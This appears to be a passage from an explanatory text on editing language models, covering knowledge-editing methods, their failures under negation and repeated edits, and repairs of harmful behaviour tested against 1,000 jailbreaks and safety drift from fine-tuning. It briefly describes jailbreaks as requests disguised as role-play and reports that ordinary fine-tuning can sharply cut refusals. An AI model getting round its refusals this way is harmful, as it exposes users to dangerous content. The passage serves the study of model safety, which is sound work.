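Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, ran a more basic test of whether edited models take account of the word "not". In one example, they edited a model to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with each of nine methods. On the best-known dataset, MEMIT's edits produced the new answer for 98% of the ordinary prompts, but also for 69% of the negated ones. When they put the negation in the edit instead, for example teaching the model that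 the language "is not English", the model still gave the answer the edit had ruled out for 82% of the ordinary prompts.

This is partly because the model computes the key at the end of the name, before it processes "is" or "is not". The edited layer therefore retrieves the same value in both sentences, and only later layers can respond to the "not". The robot had the same problem with dry and wet floors, where identical readings had to produce identical speeds.

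The failure was much less common on another dataset, where MEMIT's figure for negated prompts was only 6%, although its success on ordinary prompts was lower too, at 78%. Some of the errors may come from a general difficulty with negation rather than from the edits. But a separate test supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues asked edited versions of Qwen2.5, another open model, whether the new fact was true or false. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 86% of the original prompts but answered "true" for only 31% of the same facts.

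Training on more than the fact alone may work better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds each new fact in a story and trains the model on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Models edited this way reasoned with the new facts better than models edited with other methods, and they forgot little over five batches of edits. This method is closer to fine-tuning than to a small change in one layer, so it loses some of the precision that made weight edits attractive.

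### After a thousand edits

A model in regular use would need many corrections, and later corrections can undo earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, ROME and MEMIT left the models almost unable to answer the edited questions. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method they tried in batches reached 30% accuracy.

AlphaEdit was designed for this situation. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, Fang and colleagues reported 98.9% success, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment and got 99.3%. But accuracy on the related control prompts fell from 89% to 69%, so protecting a sample of other facts did not protect facts about subjects related to the edited ones. The method remained stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. By then the model was also worse at general tasks and at refusing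 unsafe requests.

AlphaEdit failed sooner in another study. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to two models and measured their general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Scores fell to about the level of guessing in three of the five combinations of model and method. In one of these, AlphaEdit reduced Qwen2.5's score from 63% to 28%. Anand used a different model from Suresh and Hariharan, and used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate which knowledge to protect. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they do show that how well a method works on one model is a poor predictor of how well it works on another.

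Throughout these failures, the edits' success rate stayed at 100% and the control prompts showed nothing unusual. A team that ran only these standard tests would not have noticed that the model could no longer pass an exam.

Editing can damage a model without changing its exam score. Anand also made the edits with a gentle form of fine-tuning that left the MMLU score unchanged. The edited model then used retrieved documents to answer questions about unedited facts. Each question came with one correct document, one outdated one and one written to mislead. Accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, apparently because the model had become worse at choosing which document to rely on. Real searches seldom return such a misleading mixture, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

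Newer methods may raise the limit. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Other methods still decline early. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which handles several facts about the same subject, scored 67% after 20 successive edits to a version of Llama 3 and 59% after 40.

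### Whether finding the fact helps

Causal tracing guided the choice of which layers ROME edits. This method adds noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer answers correctly, then restores the original activations in one part of the network at a time. If restoring a part brings the answer back, that part carries information about the fact. In tests, restoring activations had the most effect in the middle layers on average, and edits also worked best there.

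That agreement does not hold for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing those usual layers still worked.

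Much of the variation probably came from the last layer. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and other measures of success.

One explanation is that these edits override a fact without removing it. A strong enough new value can outweigh the old information wherever it is stored, much as training compensated for the damage in Aluguvelly's models without undoing it. In a fuzzy model, by contrast, tracing an output to the rules behind it matters in practice, because correcting the output through a rule that contributed little does the most damage elsewhere.

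### Repairing harmful behaviour

Harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to make a bomb, has no single subject to use as a key, because thousands of differently worded requests may trigger it. Researchers therefore tend to repair it by training a small, selected part of the network.

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, choose which units to edit by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts. For each layer, they train a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by the activity of the layer's units, then select the units whose activity most strongly indicates a harmful prompt. They group units that respond to similar prompts and train one shared change for each group, keeping all other weights fixed. The training examples pair plainly worded harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with helpful answers.

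The researchers tested the method on ten text models using 1,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised, for example as role-play, to avoid a refusal.

| Method | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Parameters trained, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 44.5% | – |
| LoRA (low-rank changes) | 7.6% | 4.1 million |
| NeST | 1.1% | 0.4 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0% | 7.6 billion |

The models had seen no jailbreaks during this training, so the repair extended to disguised requests that nobody had listed. It also lowered average scores from 61% to 57% on MMLU and from 74% to 69% on a set of science questions. The repaired models refused only 0.9% of harmless requests, but the test requests came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. Harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, would be a harder test.

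The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. With a different language model as judge, unsafe answers fell from 17.0% to 3.9%. The selection of units was fairly stable, with an average overlap of 77% when the researchers repeated it with different random starting points. But a selected unit doesn't come with a description of what it detects, unlike a rule containing the words "far" and "poor".

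Harmful behaviour can also return when somebody trains a safe model for another purpose. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, measured this with SafeTune, their software for comparing repairs. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary material such as mathematics, code and legal texts. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than the originals. In the worst case, training on code reduced a small Llama model's refusal rate from 78% to 14%.

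Some of the repairs in SafeTune take only seconds. The simplest subtracts a model's original weights from those of a copy with extra safety training, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the faulty model's weights. Others change only certain layers, units or circuits. Seth and colleagues point out that narrower edits depend more on having located the safety behaviour correctly.

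They tried these repairs on a medical assistant that they had fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 87.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical training | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Weight difference added at strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair of selected layers (SafeMerge) | 72.0% | 53.1% |
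| Weight difference added at full strength | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The two moderate repairs restored about half of the lost refusals. The full-strength repair, which moved the weights further in the same direction, left the model less safe than before and ruined its medical knowledge. When the robot's operators double a change to a rule's conclusion, the effect on the limit also doubles. In a language model, a change that helps at one strength can do severe harm at another, so a successful test of a small edit doesn't justify a larger one.

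In one of SafeTune's other tests, a repaired model refused 97% of harmful requests, compared with 80% before any fine-tuning. The refusal rate alone can't show whether the model had become safer or just more reluctant to answer requests in general, so helpfulness has to be measured too.

### Compared with editing rules

| | Small rule base | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | A trace lists what each rule contributed | Tracing finds influential parts, but not the best place to edit |
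| Predicting reach | The shares give the size of every shift | A formula gives the shift inside one layer, but not its effect on the text |
| Bounding side effects | Possible by calculation in simple models | Protection covers sampled facts approximately, and tests can miss serious damage |
| Range of tasks | Decisions based on a few named inputs | Almost anything people can ask in words |

The last row is a strong reason to accept the disadvantages in the other rows. If each word of a 20-word request could be any of 10,000 words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible requests. No small rule base can have a useful condition for all of them, and a list of forbidden phrases would miss most rewordings. NeST's training covered only direct requests, but the training also changed the answers to disguised ones. Because a language model generalises from examples, a repair can extend to cases that its designers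 never thought of, although this also makes it hard to predict which cases the repair will affect.

Some parts of a task can still stay outside the weights. Code can enforce an exact limit, and a language model can apply a written policy that people edit, although it may not follow the new wording. A team can handle a single wrong fact by putting the correct one in the prompt. Yang and colleagues think this may work better than changing weights for answering questions, though they didn't test it. Anand's results suggest that a model with many edited facts may be worse at recognising which document in its prompt is right, which is a reason to avoid combining the two approaches without further testing.
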